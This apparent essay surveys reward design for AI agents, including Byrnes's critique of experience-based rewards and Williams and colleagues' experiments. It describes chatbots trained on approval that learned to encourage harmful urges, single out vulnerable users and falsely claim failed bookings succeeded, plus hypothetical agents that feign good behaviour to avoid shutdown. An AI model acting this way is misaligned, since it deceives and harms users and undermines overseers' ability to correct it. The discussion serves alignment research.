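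Wang, Ma and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in it from the simulated user's personality, aims and conversation so far. This makes the score easier to inspect than the output of an ordinary reward model. They also report that scores from this kind of simulator correlate strongly with an established questionnaire about relationships, although we cannot check the scores by asking a simulated user whether she really feels better.

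During training, the chatbot came to offer much more praise and empathy, while advice remained rare. Wang, Ma and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and note that the little advice it gave became more welcome. But the reward could also have produced this style because it ignores what happens after the conversation. Suppose a woman wants to resign tomorrow without another job to go to. If praise for her courage leaves her emotion score at 90 and a suggestion to find a new job first leaves it at 60, the reward favours praise, even if she later can't pay her rent.

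### Measuring what happens to the user

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want rewards to measure consequences like the unpaid rent. They object that most rewards for language models come from "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an answer before anyone has acted on it. An agent trained this way cannot discover a better strategy if its raters underrate it. They instead propose grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment, such as exam results, the strength of a new material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air.

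People's feelings can also be grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how tasty it was, and a cooking assistant learns more from that report than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. Silver and Sutton include hunger, pleasure and pain in a long list of possible signals, alongside profit, energy consumption and likes.

An agent that maximised only one of these signals would be hard to direct towards whatever a user wanted, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, then selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep duration and step count. The user also reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts the combination accordingly.

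Suppose the marathon runner uses such an assistant. At first, its reward is 1 for every extra 1,000 steps and 1 for every extra hour of sleep. Plan X would add 4,000 steps but reduce her sleep by an hour, for a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. Plan Y would add 1,000 steps and an hour of sleep, for a reward of 1 + 1 = 2. The assistant recommends plan X. When she reports that she is exhausted, the network raises the reward for an hour of sleep to 3. The reward is now 4 − 3 = 1 for plan X and 1 + 3 = 4 for plan Y, so the assistant recommends plan Y instead.

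This reward answers several objections to comparisons because it suits one person, depends on what happens to her and can change as her needs change. The assistant still receives a single number at each step, but her complaint can alter how the network calculates it. Her promise to run with her brother does not appear in her heart rate, sleep or steps. It would affect the reward only if the assistant's plans made her break it, this left her dissatisfied, and the network could identify the cause.

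### Securing the signal

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give AI agents the motives their designers intend, argues that the proposal would fail dangerously. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he imagines a very capable agent with the fitness reward. The agent could improve the reward signal while making the user worse off. It could raise her step count by forcing her to exercise for ever, or by taking her tracker and attaching it to a paint shaker, and it could lengthen her sleep by drugging her.

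Rewarding an agent for a person's satisfaction could lead it to force her to give positive feedback, according to Byrnes. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system whose goal was human well-being would respond to people's distress and stop whatever was causing it, though he does not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could get more reward by changing the people who show them.

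He also argues that a clever way of choosing between combinations of signals will not help if every available combination would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible.

This depends on what the agent can do. An assistant that can only send messages cannot drug anyone, and good advice may be its best way of improving her sleep. If it recommends too much exercise, she can complain, as the runner did. Silver and Sutton rely on this kind of gradual correction, and compare it to how people revise the goals they set for each other when someone exploits a loophole. They acknowledge that it does not guarantee a perfect result, and that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods.

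Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by switching them off and changing the reward, and he expects this to keep working for a while. He worries about agents that plan well enough to foresee the correction. Such an agent might treat being switched off as an obstacle and behave well until nobody could stop it. The disagreement is mainly about whether people would notice a bad reward while they could still change it.

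Byrnes thinks a better reward function probably exists, because most people care about others for their own sake and he believes something in the brain's reward function makes them do so. He adds that nobody yet knows how that part of the brain works. An agent with a similar drive would have a reason to treat a user well that didn't depend on her satisfaction.

### What happens when chatbots learn from approval

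Researchers can test part of this objection without a very powerful agent. If chatbots learn to win approval at users' expense, approval is already an unsafe measure of users' good. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a version of Llama 3 that already behaved safely in almost all of their tests and trained it further, rewarding it when simulated users gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up.

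One study trained a chatbot on the reactions of simulated users in four kinds of conversation. In one, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist and described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. They approved when the chatbot encouraged these urges, so it learned to do so. In another, users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree even with extreme opinions. In a third, users wanted advice about trying something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.

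In the last kind, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking system always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked being told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. These harmful behaviours appeared after only a few rounds of training.

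Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users independent people who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were gullible or overdependent, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged only their harmful urges. Targeting them in this way gets the highest reward. Suppose vulnerable users give a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for good advice, and everyone else does the opposite. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets an average reward of 0.98, and one that encourages everyone's urges gets 0.02. One that encourages only the vulnerable users and gives everyone else good advice gets 1. Having mostly sensible users therefore does not protect the vulnerable ones if the chatbot can tell them apart.

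The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

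These results show what a chatbot can learn from users who reward harmful answers, but they don't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to give this feedback, and they concede that the simulated conversations about trying something harmful are unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users may react this way, and in their experiment a small minority was enough for the chatbot to learn to give harmful answers.

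On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

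In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes argues that sycophancy would count as "reward hacking" only if the average user disliked being flattered, and he guesses that the average user likes it a good deal. On this view, the flattering chatbot did what it was rewarded for, and the mistake was to treat users' approval as if it were the same as what is good for them. The false booking is closer to his fitness examples, because the user would withdraw her approval if she knew what had happened.

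Both cases support the first part of his objection, that training on a reaction can produce behaviour that gets the reaction but harms the person. They are weaker evidence for the second part, that a capable agent would use force and resist correction. OpenAI noticed the problem within days and restored an earlier version of the model, much as Silver and Sutton would hope. Flattery is also fairly easy to notice when every user receives it, but the chatbot that singled out 2% of users would be much harder to catch.

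OpenAI promised to test new models for sycophancy before releasing them, to invite some users to try them earlier, and to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even if its measurements looked good. The last promise means that testers' judgement can override users' average reaction. The results of Williams and colleagues suggest that tests for sycophancy will not be enough, because a model can pass them and still manipulate particular people.

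Developers are still looking for rewards in people's reactions. In 2026 Peng and colleagues used WildReward to train a chatbot and reported improvements in mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. Silver is also pursuing learning from experience outside DeepMind. According to the March blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), he has left to found Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly with about a billion dollars in initial funding.

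## Giving artificial agents emotion-like drives of their own

A chatbot trained on approval gets its reward from people's reactions, whereas animals' rewards are generated internally. Evolution has made eating, drinking, play and company rewarding, although it selects for leaving descendants. Some researchers think artificial agents would also do better with drives of their own, even if those drives differ from their designers' goals.

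### A reward that differs from the aim

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) distinguishes an agent's reward from its fitness, a score for its whole life based on what evolution favours or what a designer wants. The optimal reward function is the one that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness across the environments it might live in. The search for this function takes its name from Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011).

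Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal that lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Throughout each life, one corner had food and another had water. These locations differed from one life to the next, so each animal had to learn where to go. Each meal added 1 to the animal's fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a 10% chance at each step.

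The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Animals with each reward function lived for 75,000 steps. The obvious choice, a reward for eating and nothing else, did very poorly. The best function was this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The animal was hungry almost all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst itself did not reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone also penalised thirst.

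The size of the thirst penalty was critical. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps, so with a penalty of 0.04 per step, it spares the animal about 0.4, slightly less than the reward for a meal. With a penalty of 0.4 per step, a drink would be worth about 4, or eight meals. Animals with too large a penalty stayed hydrated but ate too seldom.

With unlimited experience, the animal would not need a penalty for thirst, because it could learn that water leads to food, as the rat learned that the tone did. But its life is short, and the immediate relief of a drink can teach it to visit the water before it has learned how drinking helps it eat. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue more generally that well-designed internal rewards can help a limited agent achieve its designer's goals. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes another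 way to find such rewards, by evolving them as small programs, some of which helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did.

A second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced something like play. The food was now in two boxes, and it escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening a box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the animal's 20,000 steps. The best reward function gave a hungry animal −0.01 just after it opened a box and −0.05 at most other times. Animals with this reward function kept opening boxes throughout the foodless half of their lives, and ate at a steady rate as soon as food appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes then.

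Singh and colleagues think that evolution made curiosity and play pleasant, even when an animal gains nothing from them at the time, because they helped earlier generations to reproduce. Fear could have a similar origin. If death were an animal's only punishment, it could never learn to avoid predators, but an unpleasant feeling at the sight of one lets it learn while it is still alive.

The experiments show that such rewards can be useful, but not that the simulated animals felt anything. They also relied on an exact measure of fitness and on thousands of simulated lives that could be discarded. A designer who wants an agent to be kind has no comparable measure of kindness, and may not be able to let the agent fail many times.

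### Appraisals, pulses and smiles

A designer can start from theories of emotion instead of searching among arbitrary rewards. Sequeira, Melo and Paiva (2011), in *Emotion-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, turned four dimensions of appraisal, including novelty and control, into reward features. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the researchers looked for the weights that gave the agent the highest fitness in each environment.

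Suppose an agent can return to a familiar bush, which scores 0.3 for food and 0 for novelty, or explore a clearing, which scores 0 for food and 1 for novelty. If food has a weight of 1 and novelty a weight of 0.1, the bush is worth 0.3 and the clearing 0.1, so the agent returns to the bush. If the novelty weight is 0.5 instead, the clearing is worth 0.5 and the agent explores. An agent with the lower novelty weight would do well where food regrows in the same place, and one with the higher weight would do well where food moves around.

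In simulated foraging tasks, agents with the best weights achieved higher fitness and overcame some of the limits of their senses. But the agent learns from the sum, so the same reward could come from novelty or from control. Although the appraisals help determine the reward, it doesn't preserve the differences between them that distinguish emotions such as fear and anger.

Other researchers have taken the reward signal from people's bodies. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) trained a network on measurements of people's pulses to estimate how the nervous system would react to a situation, such as driving too fast round a bend. An agent that used these estimates as an extra reward learned faster and with fewer collisions in a driving simulator.

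*Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning* (2019) did the same with a pleasant signal, training a reward function on people's spontaneous smiles. An agent rewarded this way explored a larger area, collided less often and kept going for longer than agents trained by other methods. The images it gathered also helped computer vision systems learn several tasks faster.

These agents use an estimate of how people tend to feel, so they no longer need an observer, unlike the taxi that learned from its audience's faces. Their reward reflects human caution or interest, but only in situations similar to the training data. It is also unclear how much the connection with emotion matters, because a reward for open space might encourage exploration just as well. A fair test would compare the smile-based reward with simple rules of this kind.

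### Emotions as settings for learning

In *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, Tiwari (2025) gives an agent three signals (stress, curiosity and confidence) that change how it learns from its reward without adding to that reward. He calls them homeostatic because each adjustment is meant to bring the agent back towards a desired internal state.

| Signal | What it measures | What it does |
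|---|---|---|
| Stress | Recent results that were worse than expected | Speeds up learning when high |
| Curiosity | Errors in predicting what will happen next | Makes actions more random when low |
| Confidence | How steady recent value estimates have been | Limits changes in behaviour when high |

Stress, σ, is a running average of disappointments:

σ ← (1 − η)σ + η × max(0, −δ)

Here δ is the reward prediction error and η determines how quickly stress rises and fades. Good surprises count as zero. The agent's step size is its usual value multiplied by 1 + λ tanh(σ), where λ sets the strength of the effect and tanh levels off at 1.

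Suppose η is 0.5, λ is 1 and the agent starts without stress. An error of −1 raises its stress to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75, at which point the agent learns about 1.6 times as fast as usual. Its learning speed can never more than double, however high its stress rises. This stress differs from mood in Eldar and colleagues' theory, which also averages recent errors but includes good surprises and changes how large a reward seems.

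Tiwari designed three tests. In one, an agent learns to balance a pole on a cart, and after 500 attempts the simulator triples gravity and doubles the pole's mass. In another, it searches a maze with a single reward. In the third, it chooses between two keys, and the rewarded key later becomes the penalised one. An agent that became stressed when the rules changed should abandon its old habits sooner. In the abstract, Tiwari presents such improvements as a hypothesis and does not claim to have measured them.

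The formulas can also produce odd results. If an agent fails so regularly that it comes to expect failure, its prediction errors shrink to zero and its value estimates stop changing. Its stress then fades and its confidence approaches its maximum, although it is still failing. A person might become resigned or depressed, but we would hardly call her confident. Low curiosity might help the agent stop failing by making it act more randomly.

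### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes, the critic of Silver and Sutton's proposal, has the more ambitious aim of finding a reward function that would make a very powerful agent care about people. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he illustrates the difficulty with two penalties, a sensible-sounding one for lying and a dangerous-sounding one for getting caught lying. In practice they are the same, because a reward function can only penalise a lie that it detects.

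People sometimes tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying, so Byrnes looks for a solution in the human brain. *Social drives 2* (Byrnes, 2025) describes part of the brain's reward function, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers how to build something similar into a machine. He has in mind a future AI that learns the way he believes the brain does, not today's chatbots, and he reports no experiments with such an agent.

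His proposal has two main parts, sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward is positive when someone thinks a friend is feeling pleasure, and negative when she thinks the friend is suffering. Approval reward works the same way, except that the friend's feelings must be about her. If the marathon runner sees her brother enjoying his new job, she gets sympathy reward. If he is delighted that she kept her promise to run with him, she gets approval reward.

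According to Byrnes, the runner gets a fainter reward from just imagining her brother's reaction when he is not there. Byrnes would not be surprised if people imagined such reactions 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and he thinks this is how pride works. Approval reward might also solve the problem of the two penalties. It responds to what the runner is thinking, so lying about a run she skipped can feel bad even if nobody else detects the lie.

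This is an unproven hypothesis about the brain. Byrnes attributes both rewards to small groups of neurons in the hypothalamus that, to his knowledge, nobody has identified. The hypothesis is also hard to test by asking people about their motives, because someone who denies imagining others' approval may not have noticed doing so.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people enjoy their enemies' suffering and want to provoke them. He would probably leave these responses out of an AI by having it treat everyone as a friend.

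### Why sympathy is not enough

Suppose an agent with only sympathy reward looks after a man whose ordinary life gives him a pleasure of 5. A constant supply of heroin would raise this to 10. He refuses it, but his refusal affects the agent's reward only through how he feels, and once drugged he will feel wonderful. The agent therefore gets a reward of 10 if it drugs him and 5 if it leaves him alone.

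Byrnes expects a powerful agent to do this to everyone, or to kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel pleasure. He calls this "ruthless bliss-maxxing". He thinks that any agent that cares only about outcomes will tend to override people who stand in its way, even if the outcome it wants is their happiness.

Approval reward is meant to make the agent also care about how it behaves. Suppose expecting people to disapprove of it for drugging a man against his will is worth −8. Drugging him is then worth 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than leaving him alone is worth, so the agent leaves him alone. But if sympathy counted twice as much, drugging him would be worth 20 − 8 = 12 and leaving him alone would be worth 10, so the agent would drug him.

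The two rewards therefore have to be balanced. Byrnes reasons that sympathy would overwhelm everything else if strong enough and have no effect if weak enough, so some range in between should let it matter without taking over. He admits the argument is not airtight and that he does not know where the range lies. Singh and colleagues found the right penalty for thirst by trying thousands of reward functions on simulated animals, but nobody could safely search this way with agents powerful enough to drug everyone.

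Approval might also restrain the agent only temporarily. An agent that respected people's norms could still change those norms little by little, until people no longer disapproved of the heroin. Byrnes replies that an agent with foresight would notice where its behaviour was leading and disapprove of it. He concludes that the problem is one of balance and is not impossible to solve in principle.

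### Whom the agent would care about

An agent also needs to recognise who has feelings that matter. According to Byrnes, cues such as faces, speech and soft touch trigger people's social drives automatically. People reliably feel these drives towards family members and not towards bacteria, but they differ over flies. An AI with similar drives might be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes leans towards tuning the agent to care about people specifically, so that it would treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to.

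Sympathy can also give people a reason to ignore suffering. If a stranger's suffering is painful to think about, a person can feel better by helping the stranger or by deciding that the stranger does not matter. An agent with a similar drive could raise its reward by no longer treating a suffering person as someone with feelings.

A reader of Byrnes's 2026 post pointed out that an agent's concern for people might fade with distance instead of stopping at a clear boundary. An agent that cared much less about people in other countries, or with other ideologies, might sacrifice them for national security. The reader also doubted that designers could keep friendship and leave out hostility, because similar processes are likely to produce both, and expected separating them to become harder as agents became more capable.

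Even a perfect copy of these rewards might not produce a kind agent. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes contrasts a person, who learns to drive in about a week, with self-driving cars, which took experts many years and billions of dollars. Readers replied that the learner has years of everyday experience and uses roads designed for people, so her reward function is probably not the main reason for the difference. Kindness may likewise depend on upbringing. Byrnes also warns that human social drives have always worked in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

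### Approval from weaker judges

The desire for approval may restrain people because others can catch and shame them, but a superintelligent agent would have little reason to fear this. Byrnes presents this problem as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist, using his own honesty as the example. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist says that a superintelligence could make plans for which getting caught was inconceivable, so nothing would hold it back. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it.

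The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about lying even when the other person would hardly mind, yet happily disagrees with people who will think less of him for it. This suggests he cares more about honesty than about avoiding disapproval. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they can't gain a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it.

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes argues that approval reward discourages even secret wrongdoing at least slightly, because secret wrongdoing resembles earlier occasions when the person got caught. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. But he is confident of this only in the short term. If the anxiety can fade after enough uneventful hours on the box, an agent's discomfort about lying might also fade after enough undetected lies.

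Powerful people provide some discouraging evidence, because they can choose whom to spend time with, and Byrnes suggests that approval reward leads them to choose flatterers. His optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Lee still needed other people's cooperation, so his example is weak evidence about an agent that doesn't need it. Byrnes concludes that pride can withstand extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way.

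Another reader questioned whether approval can explain why people punish those who break norms. If nobody yet punished dishonesty, punishing it would not earn anyone's approval. Byrnes replied that people first become angry with those who make their lives worse, and others then learn to treat anger as a sign of what someone values. This explanation relies on the hostility he would leave out of an AI. An AI might not need this hostility in a society where people already enforce norms, but it would then depend on people continuing to enforce them.

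### Pride in telling the truth

Byrnes describes two ways an agent could come to take pride in honesty. In the first, it admires particular people and wants to be what they approve of. He distrusts this method because those people can reward only what they see. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, so the agent could end up lying for approval, much like the chatbots that learned to please simulated users.

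Byrnes prefers to start with a desire that has nothing to do with people. Someone who loves wine tends to admire other wine lovers, and then becomes proud of being one. Similarly, an agent that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire truthful people and take pride in sharing the truth. Byrnes thinks he became scrupulous about honesty this way. He admits that he is unsure of the mechanism, and that nobody who knew only about computers would have invented such a convoluted plan.

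The agent he has in mind would work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and explain the options to people, even if they did not want to hear them. He prefers this plan to the alternatives, but writes, "I hate it and expect it to fail".

The reward function has to recognise thoughts about human feelings inside the agent, which is difficult. Programmers might find and label these thoughts, but the agent's understanding would keep changing. If they kept correcting the agent with new labels, it could reach situations, such as those created by a new technology, where the labels no longer matched what the programmers meant. If they stopped, the old labels could lose their meaning as the agent's ideas developed. Byrnes leans towards continuing to update the labels, but does not claim that this solves the problem.

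A reader suggested making agents averse to risk instead. Such an agent would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power, whatever its other goals were. Byrnes replied that the same preference could encourage bad advice. Suppose a company asks the agent how to stop a rival's dangerous AI and pays $500 for a plan the company likes. An honest plan might alarm the company and earn nothing, so the safest way to get the $500 is to offer a reassuring plan that will not work.

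The reader agreed that this was a flaw, but thought it would disappear if people trusted the agent to carry out its plans without their approval. Byrnes answered that an agent with that much freedom could take what it wanted without risk, so people could not use the payment to influence it. The reader disagreed, because the proposed agents would value a fixed payment just as much when they were rich.

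## Whether different values can be put on one scale

Byrnes proposes an agent motivated by sympathy as well as approval, and whether it drugs people depends on how much weight each motive gets. Any agent with several motives and one reward needs such weights, but people often seem not to have them. According to a well-known argument in philosophy, a person may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them, which would violate the completeness axiom.

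### A raise that settles nothing

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. She finds neither better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the argument that Raz and others base on such cases, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. With a raise of $1,000 a year as the improvement, it has three premises and a conclusion:

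1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The law career with the raise is better than the law career without it.
3. The law career with the raise is still not better than the music career.
4. Therefore, the original two careers are not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. If law and music were both worth 10 and the raise added 0.1, law with the raise would be worth 10.1 and therefore better than music, which contradicts the third premise.

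The same pattern occurs in preferences. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant assigning equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both pepperoni and mushroom. Pepperoni and mushroom would then have equal utility, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

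Some philosophers reject the first premise. They think one career is better, but the woman doesn't know enough to tell which. This would explain why a small raise doesn't help, because $1,000 is tiny compared with her uncertainty about how each career would turn out. But then learning more should make the choice easier, and it is harder to explain why someone who has spent ten years in each profession still can't rank them.

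### Incomparable, on a par or vague

Raz holds that the careers are incomparable, because neither is better and they are not equally good. He thinks refusing to compare is sometimes part of valuing a thing. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. According to Raz, they think that companionship cannot be exchanged for money, but they need not think it is worth more. He holds that someone who doesn't think the exchange is impossible is not capable of that kind of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

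If Raz is right, no utility function can represent the woman's values. A utility function gives each option a number, so it must either rank one option above the other or treat them as equally good, and neither would be correct.

Chang agrees that the careers are neither equal nor ranked, but she thinks they still compare in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to a hopeless one. Mozart is clearly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. Chang argues that one small drop in creativity cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series,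 including Michelangelo.

In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". One could argue in the same way that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Even if Chang is right, a utility function still can't represent how values compare, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, and she needs a fourth relation.

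John Broome's view is easier to reconcile with utility functions. He thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. For some men, it is neither true nor false that they are bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that law is better than music for this woman. There are then several acceptable ways to make "better" precise, and each gives a complete ranking. A utility function could represent any one of these rankings, but none of them is uniquely correct.

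Broome's main argument relies on a principle about comparisons that other philosophers have attacked with many counterexamples. A simpler argument for his view is that everyone already accepts vagueness, so we may not need a further, more mysterious relation. Espinoza concludes in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. That leaves the dispute between Raz, Chang and Broome open, but none of them thinks one precise number per career would correctly describe the woman's values.

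### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent what one function cannot. Suppose the woman has two, one that gives more importance to fulfilment and another that gives more to income:

| Career | Fulfilment first | Income first |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 9 |
| Law with the raise | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Music | 9 | 6 |

She prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. Both rank law with the raise above law without it. They rank law and music in opposite orders, with or without the raise, so she has no preference between the two careers. This reproduces all three premises. A large enough raise would still make her prefer law, because a law career worth 9.5 on the first function and 15 on the second would rank above music on both.

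Broome could interpret each column of the table as one way of making "better" precise. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity as a case in which it is reasonable to prefer either option, so each column could be a reasonable set of preferences. For Raz, the columns may only record which comparisons hold.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several other representations, including one that gives each option a range of utilities. In this example, the ranges alone would not show that the woman would certainly accept the raise. Law would have the range 6 to 9 and law with the raise 6.5 to 9.5, and these overlap just as each overlaps with the range for music.

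The philosopher Caspar Hare posed a further question about gambles. Suppose that one gamble gives the woman law with a raise if a coin lands heads and music with a raise if it lands tails. Another gives her music on heads and law on tails, with no raise either way. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the two results. But the first gamble guarantees her a raise, so it seems foolish to turn it down.

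If the raise adds 0.5 to either career on both functions, the first gamble, which includes the raise, has an expected utility of (6.5 + 9.5)/2 = 8 on each function, and the second has (9 + 6)/2 = 7.5. Both functions rank the first gamble higher, so using a set of functions supports taking the raise. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is right.

### Paying to end up worse off

Some philosophers argue that gaps in preferences are irrational because other people could exploit anyone who has them. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes the general method, which is to show that someone who breaks a supposed rule of rationality could end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

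Suppose the woman has the law career with the raise and gets an offer to switch to music. She doesn't prefer the law career with the raise to music, so she may accept. She then gets an offer of the law career without the raise. She doesn't prefer music to that either, so she may accept again. These two permissible choices leave her in the same law career, earning $1,000 a year less.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for transitivity, continuity and independence, so much of his case for expected utility depends on completeness.

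Someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, wants to make every trade that ruins her, whereas this woman is merely free to accept each trade. Thornley (2023) emphasises in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, rely on substantive assumptions that may be false. The argument against her depends on the assumption that she ignores what she has already given up. She can protect herself by refusing any option worse than one she previously turned down. Having given up law with the raise, she refuses law without it and stays in music. This never requires her to act against a preference, because she has none between music and law.

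The cautious rule of trading only for something she strictly prefers can make her miss an improvement. Suppose she starts with the ordinary law career and can reach law with the raise only by switching to music first. She doesn't strictly prefer music to ordinary law, so she refuses to switch and never gets the raise. Thornley made this criticism in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, which had claimed that an agent must maximise a utility function to avoid plans that leave it worse off than it could have been.

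Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule that compares whole plans. In the first story, trading twice leads to ordinary law, which is worse than keeping the raise, so the woman rejects that plan from the start. She may still keep her job or switch once to music. In the second story, she rejects staying put because it is worse than trading twice. She avoids the loss in the first story and takes the gain in the second, although she still has no preference between law and music.

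A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule only makes the woman's preferences narrow at the first moment instead of later. The objection has some merit. Once she has given up law with the raise for music, she behaves as if she ranked music above ordinary law. But nothing made her choose music in the first place, and keeping her job would have been just as reasonable. The rule stops her from choosing a bad sequence but leaves her free to choose any of the good ones.

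Philosophers have also suggested reasons to stick with a choice. One is that a career succeeds only if a person stays in it for a while, so constantly switching between two careers defeats the purpose of choosing either. Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason for one by committing to it. If so, her later preference for that option results from her decision and cannot explain it.

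### Whether acting forces a ranking

A defender of utility functions can reply that an agent has to choose. Whether the woman becomes a lawyer or a clarinettist, an observer can record her choice as the higher-ranked option.

But a single choice doesn't show that the woman has a ranking. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished choosing an option at least as good as every other from choosing one that is merely no worse than any other. If she picks music, we learn only that she doesn't think it worse than law, and that can be true even if she hasn't ranked the two.

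Repeated choices give more information. Suppose that she spends about half her free evenings at a concert and half at a restaurant, and that taking $1 off the concert makes no noticeable difference to how often she chooses each. If the two evenings had equal utility, the discount would make her choose the concert every time.

Perhaps she has a ranking but doesn't always follow it, as the Bradley-Terry formula allows. If the discount adds 0.1 to the concert's utility, the formula predicts that she will choose it over the restaurant about 52% of the time, which looks like no change. But the cheaper concert and the same concert at full price also differ by 0.1, so the formula predicts that she will choose to pay full price 48% of the time, which nobody would do.

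The defender could reply that her taste for music varies from one evening to the next, which raises or lowers how much she values both concerts together. This fits her choices, but only by giving her a different utility function each evening. That comes close to representing her by a set of functions.

The defence works better for machines, because a designer who gives an agent a single reward has to assign a number to every outcome. The agent will then consistently favour one outcome even where people have no preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI system which ranked one career or form of society highest might steer people towards it before they had made up their own minds. This harm does not arise when a person arbitrarily picks one of two careers for herself.

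### A list of rewards

Silver and colleagues said that one number can represent several objectives as a weighted sum. In response, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, recommend giving agents a vector of rewards, which is a list with one number for each objective. An animal that found water but no food might receive 0 for food and 1 for water instead of a single total.

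Adding up weighted scores can fail to represent a preference for a compromise. Suppose a woman scores three jobs from 0 to 1 on income and free time. Banking gets (1, 0), part-time gardening gets (0, 1) and teaching gets (0.4, 0.4). If the weights on income and free time add up to 1, teaching always totals 0.4, and at least one of the other jobs totals 0.5 or more. No choice of weights ranks teaching first, even if she prefers it for its balance of income and free time.

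| Weight on income | Banking | Gardening | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

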